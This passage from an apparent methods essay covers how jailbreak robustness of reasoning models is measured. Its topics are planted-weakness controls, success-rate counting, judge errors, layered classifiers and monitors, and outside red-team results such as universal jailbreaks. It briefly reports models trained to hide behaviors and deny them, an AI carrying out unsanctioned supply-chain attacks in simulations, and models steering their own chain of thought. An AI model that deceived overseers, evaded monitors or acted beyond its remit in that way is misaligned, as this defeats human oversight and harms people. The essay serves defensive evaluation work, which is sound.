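The way a tester plants a weakness also affects how strong an attack appears. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring one country, and to deny having them. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behavior with various tools. It succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained by the method that left behaviors easiest to find and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. One tool raised success from 40.2% to 86.6% on the easiest group, but no tool added more than 2.1 points on the hardest. Finding a hidden behavior is a different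 task from jailbreaking, but a tester who plants weaknesses in only one way could easily overrate an attack.

### A proposed control for a reasoning defense

The same approach could work for a reasoning-based defense. Evaluators need the weights to plant a weakness, so they would have to use an open-weight model with a similar defense, or ask the developer to prepare the copies. They could then proceed as follows:

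1. Train a copy of the defended model to misjudge harmful requests that meet one hidden condition, such as an unusual writing style, and to treat all other requests as before.
2. Check that the rest of the defense is intact. On requests that don't meet the condition, the copy should refuse as often as the original, reason at about the same length, and produce a similar four-step log.
3. Measure how often random prompts trigger the weakness, and adjust the condition until random search rarely finds it.
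4. Have a team that doesn't know the condition run exactly the attack it used on the real model, with the same budget.
5. If the attack fails, tell the team the condition and let it try again.

For step 3, let p be the share of random prompts that trigger the weakness. The chance that at least one of N random prompts finds it is:

chance of success by random search = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,000 prompts, this is 63% if p is one in 1,000 and about 10% if p is one in 10,000. The first weakness would be too easy to find, and the second would be about the right difficulty.

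Step 5 shows whether the attack failed to find the weakness or failed to exploit it. *AgentXploit* (2026) makes the same distinction for ordinary software flaws. It tests whether automated auditors can rediscover 72 real vulnerabilities in 12 projects that build AI agents. In the main test, the auditor gets the code but no description of the flaw. A separate test provides the description, so the auditor only has to exploit the flaw.

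Real weaknesses like these make a more natural control than planted ones. For a reasoning model, the equivalent would be an old version with a jailbreak the developer has since fixed. The tester would have to make sure the attacker hadn't learned the published jailbreak from its training data.

Evaluators should plant weaknesses in different steps of the safety reasoning, because an attack good at stopping a model from noticing danger may be poor at making it misapply a rule. This would partly serve the purpose of the inverted test, which checks that an attack deals with every part of a defense. Khursheed and colleagues, for another purpose, rewarded models for answering harmful requests written in one style, which is close to planting a weakness in how a model applies its rules.

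The proposal has a technical problem that the image test mostly avoids. Zimmermann and colleagues left the early layers untouched, so whatever had interfered with the attack was still there. Training a language model to have a new weakness can change the whole network, and might remove the feature that was interfering with the attacker's signal. The attack would then pass the control but still fail on the real model because of that feature, rather than because the defense works. Changing as few weights as possible would reduce this risk but not remove it.

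An attack that finds a planted weakness may still miss natural ones, which is the main limit of this test. A planted weakness has a single cause that its designers understood, while a natural one may depend on a combination of circumstances that nobody has thought of. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement, and failing is more informative, because an attack that misses a known weakness can't support a claim that a defense has none.

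Suppose Larkfield prepares 20 copies of Heron-2, each with a different planted weakness. The attack that completed 8 of the 200 forbidden tasks finds 19 of the weaknesses, and random search finds two. That makes the figure of 8 more believable. With only 20 copies, though, the attack's true rate of finding such weaknesses could be as low as about 75%. If the attack had found only six, Larkfield would have to treat 8 as a lower limit and improve the attack before publishing its claim. It could not simply scale the figure up, because the planted weaknesses are not a random sample of the real ones.

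## Counting successes: judges, repeated attempts and refusals

Larkfield's result of 8 tasks out of 200 also depends on how successes were counted. Even with a strong attack, a tester must choose the denominator for the success rate and who judges whether an answer was harmful. Different choices can produce very different rates from the same saved responses.

### Attempts, requests and the worst attack

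Suppose a tester runs three attacks once each on 100 harmful requests, and every attack succeeds on 20 of them. The average success rate is 60 out of 300 attempts, or 20%, regardless of which requests those are. But the number of requests on which at least one attack succeeds can range from 20, if all three succeed on the same requests, to 60, if no two succeed on the same request.

A security claim needs the worst-case rate. Like goodness@0.1, this rate depends on the attacks that work best on each request. To calculate it, testers have to save the result for every pair of request and attack, because a total for each attack doesn't show how often different attacks succeed on the same requests.

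Repeating one attack has a similar effect. A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Two attacks can be compared fairly only if both get the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack could succeed with any of 392 responses per request, while the older one had only one response. Even at a 1% chance per response, 392 independent responses would include at least one success about 98% of the time.

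Repeating a request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests from another team's benchmark to Llama 2 7B, using a setting that makes responses very random. With 50 tries per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. The other team had reported a success rate of about 88% for its best attack on that model, also with around 50 tries, and 31% for unaltered requests with one try each. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but most of the attack's apparent benefit may have come from the extra tries.

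The number of tries can also reverse a ranking, as it did for TAP and Best-of-N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on a small open model. The first succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and the second succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The researchers had also cut the second attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

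### When attempts are not independent

The 63% figure assumes that every request is equally hard, which is rarely true. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the search that went from 4.7% with one query to 67% with 100 would have reached 99% if all requests had been equally hard, but it never succeeded on many of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for varying difficulty by giving each request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. *Depth, Not Breadth* adds a separate group of requests whose chance of success is zero.

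Adaptive attempts also depart from the simple formula because each one uses the results of earlier ones, so the tester has to measure the curve directly.

The same problem affects tests that find no successful attacks. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. So when 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of independent attempts. But 300 attempts by one adaptive search that got stuck early are closer to a single trial, so applying this rule to them would make the result look far more reassuring than it is.

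Some tests also stop at different points for different requests, for example because the money ran out. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier curve, which can handle this. Let n_k be the number of requests on which the tester tries a k-th strategy, and d_k the number that first fall to it. Then:

share of requests still unbroken after s strategies = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_s/n_s)

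Suppose the first strategy breaks 20 of 200 requests. The tester can try the second on only 90 of the remaining 180, and it breaks 9 of those. The estimated share still unbroken is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Dividing the 29 successes by 200 would give 14.5% broken and 85.5% unbroken, which wrongly counts the 90 untested requests as having resisted the second strategy. The method assumes that the tester didn't choose which requests to drop because they looked especially hard or easy.

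*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter count, treating a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. For an attack that works 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99.97%, but the chance that all five do is 33%. The stricter figure is useful for finding out whether an attack is reliable, but it is misleading as a measure of safety because someone who wants dangerous instructions needs only one good answer.

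### How the judge changes the result

All these rates depend on a judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The crudest automatic judge looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every response without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared such a judge with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. They used eight attacks, three small open models and 50 requests. Attacks that relied on translation had the highest success rate of the eight under the phrase judge (96.0%) and the lowest under the language model (2.7%). The researchers then read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

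They also asked Llama 2 each unaltered request 100 times. The phrase judge counted at least one success for every request. The language model judge did so for half of them, and one of the researchers, reading the responses informally, put the figure at about 42%.

More careful judges disagree too. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four of them on 596 answers that people had labeled. Precision is the share of answers flagged by a judge that people also labeled harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. The last column gives the success rate that Gao's figures imply for each judge on these same answers.

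| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, by majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, a general model | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general model | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a general model | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The three general models are small and old, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a current model would probably do better. When one sentence of refusal was added before a harmful answer, with the answer itself unchanged, the three models stopped flagging between 39% and 88% of the answers they had correctly flagged as harmful. The trained classifier almost never made this mistake.

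Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors distort a comparison. If a judge catches a share t of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then on average:

reported rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so it labels 46% of all answers harmful. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it labels 60% harmful. The second model looks worse, although the two are equally safe. Testers therefore need the judge's error rates for each model separately.

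Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works only if harmful answers are about as common in the test as in the sample used to measure precision, and for a good defense they are much rarer. In Gao's sample, the trained classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless answers. With the same error rates, it would report nearly 18% for a model with a true rate of 2%, and multiplying by its precision of 0.835 would lower this only to 15%. Solving the equation above for the true rate is more accurate, although at such low rates a small error in f can change the result by more than the true rate itself. Plain refusals are easier to judge than many of the answers in Gao's sample, so the classifier would probably make fewer errors on a strong defense.

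False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. Larkfield allows 1,000 messages per task. Suppose its judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and these errors are independent. It would still report a false success on almost 10% of tasks, or about 19 of 200, even if Heron-2 never helped an attacker. That is nearly twice the 10 that Larkfield's claim allows. People should therefore confirm at least one flagged answer for each task before counting the task as broken. They should also read a sample of the answers the judge didn't flag, since checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed.

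Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found many such false alarms in practice. Of 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, people agreed that only 1,437 were. Four other automatic judges did little better than guessing on a balanced selection of these answers. The selection left out the obvious refusals, so it doesn't measure the judges' usual accuracy, but errors on flagged answers matter because those are the answers a success rate counts. In one comparison, an attack that depends on huge numbers of random tries ranked best before the researchers corrected for false alarms and worst afterward.

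### What a panel of judges can fix

Using several judges reduces errors if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, independently of the others, and an attack counts as a success only if at least four flag the answer. The panel would then wrongly flag about one harmless answer in 2,000. But if each judge catches 80% of harmful answers, the panel catches only 74%, so a strict panel can make a model look safer than it is.

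Real judges do not err independently. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one usually was too. Agreement among judges is therefore no substitute for checking their verdicts against human labels.

Judges can also disagree because they use different thresholds for success. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two automatic judges scored the same 14,560 runs of an AI agent under prompt injection. Their rates for full success were close, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but when partial compliance also counted, the rates were 7.6% and 12.6%. Testers should report full and partial successes separately so that readers can apply the definition they need.

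The way a study counts successes can greatly change the success rate it reports. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, an October 2026 study of seven open models, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first counted an answer as a success if it had at least 50 tokens and none of 20 refusal phrases. Under this rule, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time on one model and 40.8% on another. In a revised version, they added a judge that looked at the content of the answers, and the rates became 17.2% and 18.4%. The first rule had counted many answers as harmful when they were confused attempts to decode a disguised request.

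The content judge is better in principle, but nobody has validated it. It was given only the first 500 characters of each answer. It was also lenient: it counted 62.3% of one family of attacks as successes, although it labeled only a small share of those answers harmful. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt the original gap, but it doesn't establish that the two models are equally safe.

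The revision also corrected a comparison between different sets of prompts. Niloy and Rahaman had first reported that a defense which rewords each request raised one model's attack success rate by 16 points, from 44% to 60%. The 44% was measured across all five families of attack, but the 60% came from 20 prompts in two of them. On those same 20 prompts, the defense raised the number of successes only from 10 to 12.

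### Three Claude models under one panel

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published a much larger study in June 2026. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. They used four families of automated attack: h4rm3l (static), PAP (single attempt), and TAP and PAIR (both adaptive).

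An automatic scorer flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five language models then judged each flagged answer. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five agreed. The table leaves out PAIR, which the researchers ran on only some of the requests for the first two models and not at all for the third.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h4rm3l, share of attempts | 0.17% | Below 0.05% | Not run |
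| PAP, share of requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP, share of requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Share of PAP and TAP attempts that got an answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| PAP, answered prompts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| TAP, answered prompts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Static attacks almost never worked, while TAP, an adaptive tree search, succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the static rate is per attempt and the TAP rate is per request. Against Opus 4.8, static attacks succeeded 80 times in roughly 50,000 attempts, or 0.17%. If each success came from a different request, static attacks broke about 1% of requests. That is still far below TAP's 8.5%, but the gap is closer to eightfold than fiftyfold.

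The researchers' headline figure is the average success rate of PAP and TAP, which is 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. However, an attacker could use both. For Fable 5.1, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded is between 8.8%, if PAP succeeded only on requests where TAP also did, and 16.4%, if the two never succeeded on the same request. For Fable 5, the range is only 5.0% to 5.4%, because PAP hardly ever worked on it.

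Much of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under TAP came from prompts it did not answer. It returned an empty response to 44% of PAP and TAP attempts, and an empty response cannot count as harmful. Among answered prompts, TAP succeeded about equally often against the two models (9.7% and 10.1%), but Fable 5 still did much better than Opus 4.8 under PAP.

Both ways of counting are legitimate. The 5.0% counts unanswered prompts as failed attacks, so it measures what an attacker can achieve. The 9.7% measures how safe the model's answers are when it gives them. But the two models answered different sets of prompts, and Fable 5 may have left the most suspicious ones unanswered, so comparing the models on the second measure isn't quite fair.

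The strictness of the panel mattered as well. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged answers, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate at every threshold, but the order of the other two models changed:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
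| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

The first version of the study used three judges and counted an attack as successful if at least two agreed that it was. It reported a TAP success rate of 11.5% against Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% in the revision. One of the three judges confirmed 99% to 100% of the successes it was given to check, so in practice a single vote from either of the others was enough.

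People have not checked the new panel's decisions on a large scale. In a small sample, about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. The panel was right to count these answers as successes, but a judge that read only the opening would have missed them. The success rates are lower limits for these attacks, because the panel did not review answers that the first scorer had missed, and TAP had at most three rounds to refine each attack.

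Fable 5.1 appears less resistant to attacks than Fable 5, but the researchers tested it with a newer attacker model, which may explain some of the difference. They argue that it can't explain all of it, because the success rate rose far more under PAP than under TAP. Under TAP, the rate for requests about child safety even fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, and a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer. These arguments are reasonable, but only retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

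The researchers tested whole endpoints by sending prompts to each model and judging the responses, without varying or examining the reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence that automated attacks can still break these models, but they don't show how much the models' safety reasoning helped.

### Useful answers and needless refusals

A success rate treats all harmful answers as equal, though some would be of no use to anyone. StrongREJECT's scoring method tries to measure usefulness. A judge records whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, and 0 if not) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. Then:

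score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for conviction scores 0.625, and one rated 2 for specificity and 3 for conviction scores 0.375. With the cutoff of 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues used, only the first counts as a success. Reporting the average score as well shows whether a defense makes the remaining harmful answers vaguer.

A convincing answer can still be wrong. Labelers for Schwinn and colleagues counted instructions as harmful if they were an attempt to comply with the request, even if they would have failed. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model follows its rules. Testing a claim about usable instructions, such as Larkfield's, also requires someone with the right expertise to check whether the instructions would work. Usefulness is the wrong test for threatening letters or harassment, because the text itself does the harm.

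The requests need checking too. In OpenAI's study of o1, the grader may have counted permitted answers as successful attacks because it compared them with the original harmful request. Sometimes the original request is harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from a published benchmark and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed, so a model that answered all ten would look far less safe than it was.

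Evaluations should report needless refusals alongside every attack success rate. Fable 5 gave empty responses to some requests, but all 7,826 requests in that study were harmful, so we can't tell from the results whether the model also fails to answer harmless questions that sound similar. If it does, part of its low attack success rate comes from behavior that also leaves honest users without answers.

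Niloy and Rahaman's best defense, a safety reminder placed before each prompt, reduced attack success on one model from 50% to 10%. The first version of their paper reported no needless refusals on ten harmless prompts, but the revision lists needless refusals as not measured. Even zero refusals in ten would be weak evidence, because a defense that refused a quarter of harmless requests would still pass such a test about 6% of the time. A tester needs around 300 harmless requests without a refusal to put the upper limit on the needless refusal rate at 1%, and many of those requests should sound alarming, as those in XSTest do.

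## Testing the deployed system and crediting the right layer

When Fable 5 returned an empty response to a harmful prompt, the model may have refused, or a filter around it may have blocked the answer. An attacker gets nothing either way. But a test run through a company's ordinary interface measures the whole system, so a developer who claims that reasoning makes a model robust has to know which happened.

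### What surrounds the model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes four layers of protection against people who want help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks:

1. The model, which OpenAI trains to reason about its policies and refuse.
2. Activation classifiers, which read the model's internal state while it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has decided whether to block it. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have this layer.
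3. A two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations on these subjects, and a second reasoning model compares them with OpenAI's policies and blocks those that carry a high risk.
4. Account enforcement. OpenAI reviews accounts that raise enough alarms and can restrict or ban them.

Both the model and the monitor reason about safety rules, so even proof that reasoning stopped an attack would not show which of them stopped it. The layers can also depend on each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an additional monitor that checks the model's chain of thought and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions. An attack that distorts the model's reasoning might mislead that monitor too.

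### Why a strong total can hide weak reasoning

Let m be the share of attacks that get a harmful answer out of the model, and c the share of those answers that the filters let through. Then:

success rate against the whole system = m × c

The attacker succeeds 1% of the time if m is 50% and c is 2%, and also if m is 2% and c is 50%. The two systems look equally safe, but in the first the model's reasoning fails on half of attacks. If someone finds a way around the filters, or the developer offers the same model in a product without them, the success rate rises to 50% in the first system and only 2% in the second.

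Testers have to measure c on answers that the model gives under attack, because a disguise that fools the model may also fool the filter. OpenAI tries to limit this overlap by training GPT-5.6's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. It reports that the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples in a difficult evaluation set. These figures usefully measure the monitor alone, but the examples came from past traffic, investigations and synthetic data. An attacker who knew how the monitor worked and tried to evade it would probably get more past it.

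### Removing layers and attacking again

To find out what each layer contributes, a tester can remove the layers in turn and search for new attacks each time, with the same budget and the same knowledge of the defense. Replaying old attacks would give the wrong answer. An attack built for the full system is partly designed to avoid the filters, so it may be needlessly awkward once they are gone. An attack built for the bare model isn't designed to avoid the filters, so replaying it on the full system makes them look more effective than they are.

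Suppose Larkfield runs this comparison on Heron-2, treating its input and output filters as one layer and counting how many of the 200 forbidden tasks an attacker completes:

| Safety reasoning | Filters | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 4 |
| Yes | Off | 8 |
| No | On | 10 |
| No | Off | 70 |

The last row shows that both layers matter a great deal. With the filters off, safety reasoning cuts the total from 70 to 8. The first three rows alone could suggest to Larkfield that neither layer matters much, since removing the filters adds only four tasks and removing the reasoning adds only six. Those increases are small because each layer stops most of what the other would have stopped. The comparison therefore needs the full system, versions with one layer missing, versions with each layer alone, and a version with no layers. For four layers, that makes ten versions.

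The table also gives a rough check on whether the layers fail on the same tasks. The reasoning alone lets through 8 of the 70 tasks, and the filters alone let through 10. If they failed independently, the two together would let through about one task (70 × 8/70 × 10/70 = 1.1). The attacker completed four against both, which suggests tasks that get past one layer are more likely to get past the other, although with counts this small the difference could partly reflect chance.

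If Larkfield switched off all reasoning, the model would also become less capable, and its harmful answers might fail for that reason. The copy trained on the same requests and answers without the safety reasoning is a fairer comparison. Larkfield should check that this copy does ordinary tasks about as well as the original.

Bans need a different kind of test, because they depend on what a person does over many messages. Suppose each message has a chance p of getting a harmful answer and a chance b of getting the account banned instead. Then:

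chance of succeeding before a ban = p / (p + b)

With p at 1% and b at 4%, one account succeeds 20% of the time. An attacker with ten accounts that the company can't link succeeds at least once 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). OpenAI relies partly on this layer. In biology, it worries less about a single bad answer because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help, so that refusals and bans add up. That may well be right, but nobody can check it using a test account that is exempt from bans.

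### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The GPT-5.6 card contains one direct comparison of a system with and without its blocking layers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks about software vulnerabilities. The attacker completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking off, 10.0% with blocking on, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened its defenses.

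The blocking worked against this attack. But the 0% was measured on an attack that OpenAI had already studied and fixed, not in a new search for attacks on the improved system. The test also provides little evidence about the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak, presumably with blocking off too, so it evidently didn't refuse most of them.

OpenAI also tests the model without its production safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 card gives the share of adversarial prompts that each model refused:

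| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's low figures don't describe its ordinary behavior, because OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts to beat earlier GPT models. Astra's high figures come from a fixed set of prompts, and OpenAI had trained Astra against attacks from one of the sources. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in the training, and Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjusted to its replies over several turns. The model layer has very probably become stronger. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) credits new training techniques for the gain in cybersecurity, but it does not compare Astra with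 a copy that lacks safety reasoning.

We also can't subtract these figures from results for the full system. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding safeguards can't make a system refuse less, so the gap between 82.9% and the model-only 97.3% must come from different requests and scoring. With the stronger protection, Astra also answered fewer of SecureBio's harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

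Anthropic has come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, but only for prompt injection. It ran tests with reasoning on and off, without the separate injection filters, and got mixed results. Because the tests turned off all reasoning, not only the safety reasoning, they don't measure what the safety training added.

Outside testers have run models with some layers removed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, turned off Astra's cyber classifiers for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards again for a capability test published on December 1, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Neither test involved jailbreaks, but the same kind of access would allow most of the comparison described above.

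### Expert hours as a measure

A success rate depends on which requests and attacks the tester chose. AISI also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to what a developer wants to know about a skilled attacker.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. AISI tested both for biological misuse and found a universal jailbreak for each. The first jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes because it used a weakness that was already public. The second required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times the effort.

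The 40-fold improvement is large, but it rests on one attack per system, and much of the difference comes from whether a working attack happened to be public. AISI links the progress to three changes: better safety training, including deliberative alignment; extra monitors, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers; and faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. Because the 40-fold figure measures whole systems, we can't use it to determine how much each change contributed.

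Two other findings make it doubtful that reasoning provided most of the protection. The first is that AISI needed much less time to break the same model on harmful requests outside biology. A model that understood its rules and reasoned from them should resist attacks fairly evenly across subjects, whereas an extra monitor may cover only one. However, AISI points out that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend, which would help every layer.

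The second is that more capable models were hardly more robust. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Good general reasoning evidently doesn't protect a model much by itself, though training a model to reason about safety in particular still could.

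AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by that report, and has since found them in newer models. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and that they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

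OpenAI describes tests of Astra's safeguards by SecureBio and four private firms. The firms looked for jailbreaks that defeated the safeguards without making the model less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and then worked to block them. The card doesn't report how many hours the experts spent, so we can't compare Astra with the older systems on AISI's measure.

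### What "none found" means on FAR.AI's leaderboard

Few organizations can repeat AISI's tests because expert time is expensive. *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organization FAR.AI, uses a cheaper method that allows the same test on every company's model. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and made 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced tester then chose another 500 by hand. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber threats.

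The tests took place in June and July 2026 through each company's ordinary programming interface:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower limit only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower limit only |

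The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, and more than three quarters of the expert's choices did. None worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many jailbreaks could still exist despite the zero successes. When 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that work is about 0.3%. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so even a share of 0.3% would mean at least 300,000 working jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make a share that high less likely, but they aren't a random sample, so we can't calculate an exact limit from them.

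The scoring could also have undercounted successes. In a sample of 600 human-labeled responses, the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. If they missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely above the cutoff. The misses were evidently uneven, since so many combinations passed on Grok 4.5, but some weaker universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. FAR.AI argues that the graders' error rates were similar enough across models to leave the ranking unchanged, which is plausible given the size of the gaps between models.

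The most important limitation is that every attack was static. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target because running them on so many combinations and requests would have cost too much, but it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the best-protected models. In February 2026, AISI had already introduced an automated attack of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against such models.

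FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the week after GPT-5.6 Sol's release, while AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing shortly before it. OpenAI's late fixes may explain some of the difference, but AISI's experts could also adapt their attacks and had far more information about the defenses.

"None found" also refers only to universal jailbreaks, so an attack that worked on half the requests in an area would not count. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the Italian study with the panel of five judges, an adaptive attack that adjusted to each request separately succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. Both results can be correct, since Fable 5 appears to resist the common reusable jailbreaks very well, but a patient attacker can still get some harmful answers out of it.

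These results don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the other defenses. FAR.AI tested most models at high reasoning levels because it assumed this makes them harder to break, but it did not vary the level to check. It attributes the best results to more than a year of work on several layers of defense at Anthropic and OpenAI. Even for a whole system, one overall grade can mislead. Between Grok 4.3 and 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks the expert found in biology fell from 10 to none, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose.

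### What outside testers need

Outsiders who want to test hidden reasoning need more than an ordinary customer's access:

- the model's raw chain of thought for every attempt, because a summary may omit the step that failed
- a record of which layer stopped each attempt
- the ability to turn off each layer, and a comparison model trained without safety reasoning
- accounts that the company won't ban during the test, plus some ordinary accounts for testing the bans
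- the right to publish success rates that the company dislikes

The GPT-5.6 tests provided part of this. OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies, immediate feedback from the classifiers and the monitor's chain of thought. Four private firms also got the feedback and the monitor's chain of thought. This access helps testers a lot in getting past the monitor, but it didn't include GPT-5.6's own reasoning, so a tester could learn why the monitor blocked an answer without learning why the model gave it.

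For Astra, OpenAI's testers could read the model's chain of thought and used it to work out why attacks failed. The four private firms learned which stage had blocked their attacks. Outside testers could complete the four-step log if they had the same access as OpenAI's staff.

Even the raw chain of thought is limited as evidence, because some models can control what they write in it to some extent. OpenAI found that when the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers of newer models therefore have more reason to check that changing the reasoning changes the answer, and for this they need to be able to change the reasoning as well as read it.

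Two arrangements from late 2026 give some outsiders much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

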